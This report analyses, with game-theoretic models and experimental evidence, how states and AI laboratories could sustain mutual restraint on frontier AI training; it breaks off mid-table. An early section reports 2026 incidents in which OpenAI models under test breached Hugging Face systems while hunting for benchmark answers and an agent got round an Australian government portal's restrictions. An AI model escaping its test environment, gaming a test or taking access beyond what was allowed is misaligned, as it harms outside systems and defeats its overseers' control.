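# How states and AI laboratories can sustain cooperation on the risks of AI training

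## The shared risk and why each party is tempted to race

States, or the companies that build the most capable AI systems, cooperate on the risks of AI training when they slow that work or make it safer because others have agreed to do the same. An accident at one company can hurt people in other companies and countries, so no company or state can make itself safe just by being careful, and one that holds back alone loses ground to those that carry on. Arms control and environmental treaties address similar problems, and much of the theory comes from those fields. In this report, the frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of going beyond them. The companies that do this work are usually called laboratories.

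### Training, use and where the danger lies

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers. In training, the developer runs text, and later practice tasks, through the model on thousands of chips and adjusts the numbers until the output improves. When a customer uses the finished model, a process called inference, chips apply the numbers to the request without changing them and produce an answer. Both training and inference need compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two countries, divides a laboratory's compute among three uses: serving customers, capability research (which trains stronger models) and safety research (which makes models less likely to cause harm). A chip being used for one of these is not available for the others.

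Training also has two main stages, pre-training on a mass of internet text and then post-training on specialised data and tasks. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay on American fears of China, Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training would fall from 67% to 7%. By that estimate, a promise that covered only pre-training would soon leave out most of the compute used for training.

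Gan distinguishes two dangers. The danger from using a model of a given capability builds up month by month, while the danger from training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, builds up with each gain in capability. A pause in development stops only the second. Training risk is the chance that developing a more capable system causes serious harm, including harm outside the developer's country. This harm can occur before a model is released, because developers test models during development, and a test may give the model tools and internet access.

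Two incidents in 2026 followed that path. In July an intruder broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's data-processing pipeline, then gained higher privileges and moved through internal infrastructure, taking tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. One of them was a pre-release model more capable than anything OpenAI had put on sale, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and, according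 to Fortune (2026), were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in a later technical report that it had missed several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments.

The other incident crossed a national border. On June 18 an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on its own to carry out a task) was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. When an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics denied it some of the information, the agent got round the restriction, wrote files to an internal server and opened files that were not public. OpenAI discovered this on August 11 and notified the Australian agency on September 10, 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.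 It sent the notice to a public mailbox for disclosures. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quoted OpenAI's explanation that "our models took actions we did not intend". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The damage was small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how bad a catastrophe could be, but they do show that an agent being tested inside one company can reach systems that had no part in the test. They also show how hard it is for the operators of those systems to detect the intrusion or trace its source. Hugging Face caught the intruder but could not identify its owner, and the Australian government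 noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it.

### The parties and the distance between them

The states that matter most are the United States and China. American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to the capability index of Epoch AI, a research institute. The best-known American laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Chinese laboratories include DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The main chip suppliers are Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. A government that controls the sale of chips can slow a rival without the rival's consent. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu has delayed its releases for lack of advanced chips, after Washington tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms. Qian writes that China generates about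 twice as much electricity as the United States, but that power cannot replace the chips and memory China lacks.

Thegap between the United States and China depends on how it is measured. The latest estimate in months, from an Epoch AI report cited by Tom's Hardware in November 2026, puts the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Tom's Hardware article suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. Earlier estimates are similar. Epoch AI's index, which covers models up to December 2025, gave an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

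Six to nine months is a better guide to the gap than a much narrower figure that circulated in October. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the Chinese deficit had shrunk from 15% to 3% within the year. The 3% is a difference in scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek had 81.1 points and Anthropic's model had 83.4. Points do not convert into months, and the gap was wider on Artificial Analysis's broader index, where the leading US and Chinese models scored 65 and 47 in November.

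### What the parties could promise

Restraint means deliberately slowing, capping or pausing capability work while others are expected to do the same. Some of the promises below are forms of restraint, and others only support it.

- A compute cap sets a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may put into training a system. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that progress would continue under a cap, since better data and algorithms get more out of the same computation.
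- In a pause, capability research stops for an agreed time. Safety research carries on in Gan's version, and the gap between leader and follower stays where it was.
- Matched safety research commits the party that is behind to the leader's safety programme. It can accompany a pause, and it has a price, because the compute has to come from somewhere.
- Disclosure means declaring large data centres and keeping training records that an auditor can read. It slows nobody by itself.
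- Notice of incidents is a duty to tell the other side when a system has done something dangerous. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American international broadcaster, that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such events, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold.

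Laboratories could make any of these promises to one another, and a government could make them law for the laboratories under its jurisdiction. No authority can do the same for governments, so an agreement between states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state must prefer to join it and to keep it without being compelled.

### The payoff table

Whether a party would prefer to keep such a promise depends on what it gets by breaking it. Gan gives example payoffs for two governments that each choose between restraint and racing (advancing capability as fast as possible). A breakout is a secret advance by one side while the other keeps to restraint. Each cell shows the payoff to the country whose choice is listed at the left, and one number is enough because the example treats the two countries alike.

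| | The other country restrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Race** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each number is the value a country enjoys if no catastrophe happens, times the chance that none happens, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1. Control over the technology is worth another 4, which the countries split evenly if they make the same choice and which goes whole to a lone racer. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. Hence:

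- both restrain: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- restraint while the other races: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

If its rival holds back, a government gets a payoff of 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by holding back too. If the rival races, the government gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Of the 1.5 that each loses, 0.9 comes from the higher risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the cost of development.

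Gan writes that no evidence shows how much survival or control is worth, and offers the numbers as an illustration. The argument depends only on their order. Each side ranks breakout above mutual restraint, mutual restraint above mutual racing, and mutual racing above restraint while the other side races. Laboratories can face the same order, with a commercial prize in place of strategic control. They may well be more tempted to race than states are, since much of the harm from an accident short of catastrophe falls on people who are neither their owners nor their customers.

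The reward for a breakout comes partly from free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. The lone racer faces a 20% risk only because its rival is holding back. At the 40% risk of a full race, the same breakout would bring 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, less than mutual restraint. Countries outside an agreement can free ride in the same way. Finke holds that the risk falls on all of humanity and not just on the states that develop AI, so a state that never signs still gains from the signatories' caution. Economists describe a related problem with common-pool resources, such as fish stocks, which are hard to fence off and leave less for others when one user takes from them. The counterpart in AI is the shared margin of safety. Each developer that trains a stronger model before anyone understands it uses up some of that margin, keeps all of the gain and bears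 a fraction of the danger.

### When it is a different game

Different beliefs about the risk can change the game. If a government comes to think that a single racer is nearly as dangerous as two, it might put the chance of catastrophe from a lone breakout at 38% instead of 20%. Under Gan's formula, the breakout is then worth 0.62 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.3, less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint. The two are equal at a risk of 34%. Above that, with the other values unchanged, the sides are in an assurance game, in which each prefers restraint if the other restrains and racing if the other races. Cooperation then doesn't require punishment, but each side has to be confident that the other will show restraint. At a 38% risk, restraint against a racing rival is worth only 0.42, and a government would have to be about 74% sure of its rival's restraint before its own became the better choice.

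In deadlock, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so no bargain over restraint is possible. Gan's model excludes this case because it assumes that racing together is always riskier and more expensive than pausing together. Deadlock could arise if governments held other beliefs. They might believe that delay forfeits great benefits. If a pause reduced each country's payoff by more than 1.7 instead of 0.2, mutual restraint would be worth less than the race. A government might also be confident of winning. If it expected nine tenths of the control and thought the risk stayed at 20% however many raced, it would value the race at 0.8 × (1 + 3.6) − 0.8 = 2.88, which is more than the value of mutual restraint. Two governments can both believe this, although at least one must be wrong.

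It is uncertain which game the United States and China are in, and the evidence is mixed. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or more. A government that thought a lone breakout was that dangerous would be close to the assurance game. But Finke's evidence for such fear is a statement signed by leading figures in AI from both countries, and their governments may not share their fears.

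American policy looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, or worse. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead over China allows. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies implied that larger was always better. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, sees the difficulty on the Chinese side too, because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Qian thinks the American fear owes more to psychology than to any measured gap. If that is right, better information about the rival could partly replace a treaty in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a government does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back.

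## How repeated dealings can make restraint pay

In Gan's example, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but the two governments choose only once. Real governments and laboratories choose again with every budget, chip order and training run. A country that breaks a pause this year will face the same rival next year, and the rival can retaliate. A country considering a violation therefore has to weigh one year's gain against the losses that may follow in later years.

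### The arithmetic of a trigger strategy

Suppose the two governments play Gan's game every year, with the same payoffs and no fixed end. Each follows a trigger strategy, which means it keeps to restraint until it detects a violation and then switches to racing. In the harshest version, the switch is permanent. T is the payoff for breakout (3.2), C is the payoff for mutual restraint (2.5) and R is the payoff for mutual racing (1.0).

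How much the later years count depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next period's payoff compared with today's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes next year and 0.81 if it comes the year after. A payoff of C every year from now on is worth C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A government thinking about a breakout compares two streams:

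- restraint: C/(1 − δ)
- breakout: T this year and R in every later year, or T + δR/(1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good if C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the example payoffs, the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32, so a government that valued next year's payoff at at least a third of this year's would keep the pause. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the same condition in another form and points out that permanent retaliation is the strongest punishment available. Below 0.32, therefore, no milder strategy could sustain mutual restraint either.

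The discount factor reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A government that values next year at 95% of this year, but sees only a 60% chance that the contest will still be open by then, has a discount factor of 0.57. A laboratory that may run out of money within the year has a low discount factor, however responsible its managers are. A round lasts as long as it takes the other side to notice a violation and respond, so late detection also delays the rewards of restraint.

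The general result behind this arithmetic is the folk theorem, named for having circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state and extend it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player, on average, more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. Some set of strategies produces that outcome, and no player gains by being the only one to depart from them. In Gan's game the worst a rival can do is race, and a government that races back still gets 1.0. Patient governments can therefore sustain any feasible pair of averages above 1.0, including 2.5 each.

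A threat is a weak deterrent if the party making it would rather not carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the theorem holds for two patient parties even when each must be willing to carry out its threats. After any violation, both parties punish for a set number of rounds and then return to the agreement. If either fails to punish, a new punishment period begins. With three or more parties, Fudenberg and Maskin's proof requires an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who punished.

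The theorem is of limited use because it allows so many outcomes. It supports equal restraint, but also a deal in which one country races every fourth year while the other always holds back, with average payoffs of about 2.7 and 2.0. Racing forever is also an equilibrium. Repetition makes restraint possible without making it likely, and two governments that want restraint could still fail to agree on the terms.

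### When one breakout can win for good

All of this assumes that the victim of a breakout can still retaliate, which is doubtful in AI. A developer could use a stronger model to build the next one faster, and its rivals might never catch up if it gained its lead in secret.

A small change to the arithmetic shows how much depends on this. It is an illustration, and it goes beyond Gan's model. Let q be the chance that one undetected round of breakout wins the contest for good, so that the violator collects T in every later round. With chance 1 − q the rival recovers, and both race from then on. The breakout is now worth T this round, followed by an average of qT + (1 − q)R in each later round. Setting this against C/(1 − δ) and solving as before gives

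δ ≥ (T − C)/[(1 − q)(T − R)] = 0.32/(1 − q).

The required discount factor is 0.42 at q = 0.25, 0.64 at q = 0.5, and 0.80 at q = 0.6. Above q = 0.68 it exceeds 1, so no amount of patience is enough, because in most cases nobody will still be able to carry out the threat.

This is the main reason to doubt that the optimistic conclusions of repeated-game theory carry over to AI. The classic cases of cooperation between enemies have a low q. In the First World War, soldiers in opposing trenches kept up truces against the orders of their high commands, without friendship or formal agreement. No single raid could win the war, so a unit that broke the truce could expect to come under fire soon after. Tariff disputes are similar, because a country that has been cheated for a year can still retaliate as strongly as before.

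Nobody has measured q for AI, and it probably differs between states and laboratories. A government can intervene against a domestic laboratory that has pulled far ahead, but no authority can do this to a state. The calculation also keeps Gan's payoffs fixed from round to round, although the danger may grow as systems become more capable.

### A known last round

Restraint also fails between fully rational players if they know in advance how many rounds they will play. Suppose both governments know that the tenth year will be the last. In that year they have no future to protect, so both race, as they would if they played only once. Both can foresee this in year nine. Since nothing they do then will change year ten, they race in year nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

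An AI race could have such an end if both sides expected some level of capability to decide the race and agreed on roughly when it would arrive. A pause with a fixed expiry date is less of a problem than it looks if the parties will keep dealing with each other afterwards and remember how each behaved.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that a little doubt can stop the unravelling. In their main model, player A thinks there is a small chance that player B follows tit for tat, which means restraining first and then doing whatever the other side did in the round before. B is actually an ordinary calculating player. If B races while A is restraining, B reveals that it isn't following tit for tat, and both race from then on. B therefore does better to behave like a tit-for-tat player until the end is near. A also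 does better to restrain, even though it suspects that B is pretending.

The number of rounds in which either side races then has an upper limit, which depends on A's initial doubt and not on the length of the game. With Gan's payoffs and a 10% chance that B is a tit-for-tat player, the proof guarantees restraint only while more than 43 rounds remain, which is more than three and a half years if a round is a month. Even that guarantee does not cover equilibria that are worse for both players than some other equilibrium. Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose, so restraint may last much closer to the end, but the guarantee is of little use in a short race.

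In a second version, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other has the preferences of the assurance game, and so prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner. Cooperation can then last until the final few rounds, but only if both players have this doubt, and even then it is one of several possible outcomes. A government that has convinced everyone it would always exploit a rival's restraint can no longer sustain cooperation this way.

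Uncertainty about the end date can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two governments are unlikely to have common knowledge of when an AI race will finish. Experiments also give some support for the role of doubt. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly and found that it predicted behaviour well.

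These results share a weakness with the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that a tiny chance that an opponent is irrational in the right way can support any outcome that endless repetition could support. Whether doubt leads to restraint therefore depends on what the parties suspect about each other.

### Tit for tat

With a permanent trigger, one violation, or one event that merely looks like a violation, ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat punishes only for as long as the other side keeps racing. It became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In the first, 14 game theorists submitted programs to play a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. The second drew 62 entries, some from readers of personal computer magazines, and each match had about a 0.35% chance of ending after any round.

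In *The evolution of cooperation*, first published in 1984, Axelrod (2006) attributes tit for tat's success to four qualities. It is never the first to defect, it retaliates when provoked, it forgives once the other side returns to cooperation, and its rule is simple enough for an opponent to recognise. Axelrod adds that a small cluster of players using this strategy can gain a foothold even where most others defect.

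In Gan's game, tit for tat needs only slightly more patience than a permanent trigger. A violator could race for one round and then restrain while the rival races in response, after which both return to restraint. The violator gains 0.7 in the first round and loses 1.9 in the second, when it gets 0.6 instead of 2.5. This isn't worth doing if δ is at least 0.7/1.9, or about 0.37.

The tournaments are still weak evidence for AI. At a 0.35% chance of ending per round, a match in the second tournament had an expected length of about 290 rounds, so future rounds carried nearly all the weight and no single move could decide the outcome. Axelrod also ran an evolutionary simulation, in which successful programs multiplied. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced the success of cooperation there to the limited set of strategies that Axelrod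 had allowed. The restriction turned a game whose only equilibrium is defection into one with many cooperative equilibria and no equilibrium of pure defection. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the original structure, exploiters eventually wiped out cooperation, although partial cooperation could flourish for a long time first.

### The temptation to forgive

A threat of endless racing has another defect. Suppose one government has cheated. Carrying out the threat would give each side 1.0 a year forever, while returning to the pause would give each 2.5. The victim could propose that they overlook the violation and resume the pause, and the violator would gladly accept. If a government expects this before it cheats, the threat won't deter it.

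Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that players who can talk to each other will not stick to a punishment if both would be better off under another arrangement they find credible. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another of its continuations.

The remedy is a punishment that the victim does not want to cut short. In the prisoner's dilemma, the violator returns to restraint while the victim races for a time, and then both return to the agreement. With Gan's payoffs, the victim gets 3.2 in each round of this penance, more than the 2.5 from mutual restraint, so it gains nothing by forgiving early. The violator gets 0.6. Racing would give it 1.0 in that round but would restart its penance. One round of penance is enough to deter a breakout if δ is at least 0.37, and at that level the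 violator also prefers to serve the penance. Patient players can therefore sustain mutual restraint even if they can renegotiate.

This works less well in other games. Farrell and Maskin calculate that when two firms compete on price, an agreement that maximises their joint profit survives renegotiation only if each firm gets nearly a third of the profit or more. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that nearly all two-player games have at least one efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof agreement if the players are patient enough. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired the proof by making its conditions slightly more demanding. The penance calculation for Gan's game doesn't depend on that proof.

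In practice, it is hard to get a violator to accept penance. A country that had secretly moved ahead in AI would have to stop its capability work while its rival caught up or overtook it. A government might agree to this if it had gained little from cheating, but it would have no reason to if it had gained a decisive lead, so penance fails in the same cases as the permanent trigger. Penance also puts the rest of the world at risk along with the two countries, because a catastrophe is more likely when even one country races than when both hold back. Laboratories may find penance easier to arrange, for instance as a delayed release or a transfer of computing time to the injured party.

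### What people do in experiments

Theory does not settle whether people who could cooperate actually do. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In most of these experiments, a random draw after each round decided whether the same pair would play another, so the probability of continuing served as the discount factor. Participants played several of these repeated games, usually with a new partner each time.

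The table shows the share of participants who cooperate in the first round, as predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pooled data. The payoffs are close to Gan's, although a participant loses somewhat more by cooperating alone.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

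Raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% increases cooperation by only 13 percentage points among beginners, but by 61 points in the fifteenth game. With experience, people learn to cooperate when another round is likely and to stop when it is unlikely. The United States and China will not get 15 practice runs at an AI agreement, so the first column may be the better guide to them, although governments can draw on their experience of other agreements. Participants were also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of a game if their previous partner had opened with cooperation, even though the new partner was usually a different person.

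An uncertain ending seems to encourage cooperation, even when the expected number of rounds is the same. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed, known length, matched for expected length. The survey reports significantly more cooperation in the games that ended at random. It also cites an experiment on contributions to a common fund that found no such difference in the overall level of contributions, so the question remains open.

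Experiments also support the threshold for δ as a necessary condition for stable cooperation, but not a sufficient one. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation fell to low levels as participants gained experience in games where it could not be an equilibrium. In the pooled data, by the seventh game, 14% of participants cooperated in the opening round where theory ruled out stable cooperation, and only 49% did where theory allowed it.

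The reason seems to be fear of being the only one to cooperate. The formula (T − C)/(T − R) leaves out the loss from restraining while the other side races, because it is derived on the assumption that the other side will start with restraint, and real players can't be sure of that. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also ask whether cooperation is risk-dominant, meaning that a player would choose it even if the other were equally likely to follow a permanent trigger or to defect throughout. For Gan's payoffs, the threshold for this is 0.42. Even in games where cooperation was risk-dominant, only 56% of participants opened with it by the seventh game. Rates were high only where cooperation remained the better choice for a player who seriously doubted that the other would cooperate.

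In Gan's game, the confidence a government needs in its rival to choose restraint depends on the discount factor. At 0.35, just above the basic threshold, it would have to be 79% sure that its rival was following a trigger strategy and not simply racing. At 0.5 it would have to be 33% sure, and at 0.8 only 7%. The required confidence is much higher if a decisive breakout is possible. If q is again 0.5 and a country that loses for good gets 0.6 in every later round, the required confidence at a discount factor of 0.8 rises from 7% to 57%. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium in that case, since 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.64, but participants in experiments often fail to reach equilibria of this kind.

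When people cooperate, they behave much as the theory supposes, and hardly anyone cooperates unconditionally. In 15 of the 17 settings where researchers estimated strategies or asked people for them, Dal Bó and Fréchette find that three strategies (always defecting, the permanent trigger and tit for tat) account for most of the behavior.

### From players to states

Unlike participants in an experiment, who know the payoffs and see every move, states often don't know what the other side wants or what it has done. *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane, 1985) identifies three conditions that affect whether states cooperate when no authority stands above them: how much their interests overlap, the shadow of the future, and the number of players. The first two appear in the arithmetic above. Interests overlap more when mutual restraint is worth much more than mutual racing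 and only slightly less than a breakout, and the shadow of the future is the discount factor.

Axelrod and Keohane add that perceptions always matter and often determine the outcome. A government acts on what it believes the payoffs and q to be. If officials in Washington or Beijing are convinced that the first country to reach some level of capability will win for good, they will treat q as close to 1, and the promise of future cooperation will not persuade them to hold back, even if they are wrong. Evidence about how quickly a follower can catch up might then encourage restraint more than a harsher threat would.

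States also deal with each other on several issues at once. Axelrod and Keohane argue that whether reciprocity works depends on how these issues are linked and on the institutions in which states negotiate. If Washington answered a Chinese violation by tightening its controls on chip exports, Beijing might see this as a move in the trade dispute rather than a response to the violation, and retaliate on trade. An agreement that specifies the response to each violation in advance makes this misreading less likely. Laboratories within one country have fewer such disputes to keep separate, but their promises to one another also depend on what their government wants from the AI race.

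Governments can change the game they are in, for example by dividing a long pause into short stages and starting each stage only after both sides have shown that they complied with the last. This would lower q by leaving less time for either side to advance secretly before the other could respond.

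## How a shared catastrophe changes the race

In the repeated game, a government restrains itself because it fears how its rival would respond to a breakout. But a developer that races may also cause a catastrophe that ruins its own position along with everyone else's. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking companies that share this danger would slow down without a government forcing them to. They wrote the paper in September 2026, the same month that Dario Amodei called for slower development and the heads of other American laboratories voiced support.

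### Two companies and a safety threshold

In the model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A company's capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two companies' capabilities. The safety threshold is the most capability the world can handle. It might represent the state of research on controlling AI systems or how well institutions have prepared. It rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and one, whatever the companies do.

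There is no risk of catastrophe while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. The hazard rises with the frontier's distance above the threshold and is the same for both companies, however slowly one of them goes. A catastrophe permanently ends both companies' profits.

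The companies can avoid all risk by advancing along the threshold at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. If the frontier is already above the threshold, existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up with them, even if the companies pause completely.

Until a catastrophe happens, a company with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns a profit of e^(αA − βB) per unit of time. Here α measures what the company gains from its own progress, and β what it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both companies earn more when they advance equally. The companies discount future profit at a rate r, and a higher r means less patience.

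### Where restraint becomes possible

The hazard keeps changing during a race because the frontier moves further from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the changing hazard. In one of their examples, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, the effective hazard is 0.9. The actual hazard starts at zero, passes 0.9 after about 0.28 units of time and keeps rising.

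From a tie on the threshold, the two simplest futures have these values, per unit of the profit a company earns at the start:

- both pace forever: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400
- both race forever: 1/(r − (α − β) + effective hazard) = 1/2.9 = 0.345

Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. This is the profit growth that each company gives up when both slow from full speed to speed g. A company that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)α or 1.0 in the example, because it does not benefit from a slower rival. This larger loss gives a second cutoff.

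| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Either racing or restraint |
| Above 1.0 | Restraint, but not universal racing |

Below 0.5, permanent restraint cannot last, because either company can guarantee itself more than restraint offers by going at full speed. Above 1.0, universal racing breaks down, because a company with a lead would gain by holding the frontier at the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows. Between these values, the situation resembles the assurance game.

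Even the lower cutoff is high. If restraint cut each company's profit growth by 20 percentage points a year, the effective hazard would have to be at least 0.2 a year for restraint to last. For a steady hazard, that means about an 18% chance of catastrophe within the first year. At any lower risk, companies that cared only about profit would race. In the model, a company's only loss from catastrophe is the end of its own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also took account of the harm to society.

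Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs. A race becomes less dangerous because the frontier moves away from the threshold more slowly, which weakens the reason for restraint. But the companies also give up less by holding back, and this effect is at least as strong. Patience also makes restraint easier, because a patient company gives more weight to the high hazards late in a race. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to the frontier's distance from the threshold, every company racing can still be an equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

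### Why slowing down alone fails

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with a leader that has a capability of 0.20, exactly at the threshold, and a follower at 0.10. The leader slows to speed 1/2 while the follower keeps racing, so the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. During that time there is no danger, and the leader's profit stays constant because its own progress adds as much to that profit as the follower's progress subtracts.

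This safe interval is worth 0.150 per unit of the leader's initial profit, and discounting gives later payoffs a weight of 0.549. If the follower keeps racing, the leader will race too, and the total is 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.345 = 0.3396. Racing from the start would have brought slightly more, 0.3448. The leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, after which the race is as dangerous as before.

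If the follower slows down after catching up, the leader's decision to slow down is worth 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.400 = 0.370, which is more than racing is worth. So whether the leader gains by slowing down depends on what the follower does after catching up.

In this example, the leader loses only about 1.5% by slowing down alone. Modest concern for the public or a small subsidy would make the temporary slowdown worthwhile for the leader, but only the follower can make it last.

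Restraint in this model also requires the leader to let the follower catch up, which American policy currently aims to prevent. Starting early matters too, because the leader pauses to let safety and its rival catch up only when the frontier is slightly above the threshold. If safety is far behind, waiting costs too much profit and exposes the company to danger for too long, so the leader races forever, even if its rival would have been willing to slow down once they were level.

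### A threat that both sides would carry out

In these equilibria the companies respond only to their current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also examine strategies that depend on past conduct, including the permanent trigger from the ordinary repeated game. When the companies start tied on the threshold, the trigger sustains restraint if and only if joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing at every level of capability. Under the profit formula above, this condition again holds exactly when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

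Unlike the discount-factor threshold in Gan's game, the condition does not include a temporary gain from cheating. Each company can see the other's capability and respond immediately, so a violator never gets a round of racing alone.

The threat to race is also credible. Fudenberg and Koh's proof assumes the hazard never rises above the second cutoff, (1 − g)α, so a company whose rival is racing would rather race than slow down. But carrying out the threat exposes both companies to the catastrophe they wanted to avoid, which gives them a further reason to forgive a violation.

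Cooperation between companies does not necessarily make the public safer, either, because two companies could keep to an agreement that leaves everyone else in danger. For some values in the middle region, with a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the companies take turns at risky development, which leaves both companies better off than pacing does.

### What a company can hide before release

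The trigger strategy depends on each company seeing what the other has built, but laboratories finish models months before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. Until a company deploys a capability, its rival can't see it, and the capability creates neither profit nor risk. If one company secretly starts to race while its rival keeps pacing, the rival doesn't notice for L units of time. By then the racing company has a lead of L(1 − g), which the rival may never close.

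If the effective hazard is below the first cutoff, restraint cannot last, however short the lag. If it is above the second, restraint can survive a lag of any length. If it is between the two and the hazard itself always stays below the second cutoff, restraint can last only up to a maximum lag. The table gives this maximum for α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, assuming a constant hazard above the threshold. A company racing against a stationary rival multiplies its profits about sevenfold in one unit of time, and the last column shows how much its profits would grow during each lag.

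| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag, in units of time | Profit growth of a lone racer over that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 19% |
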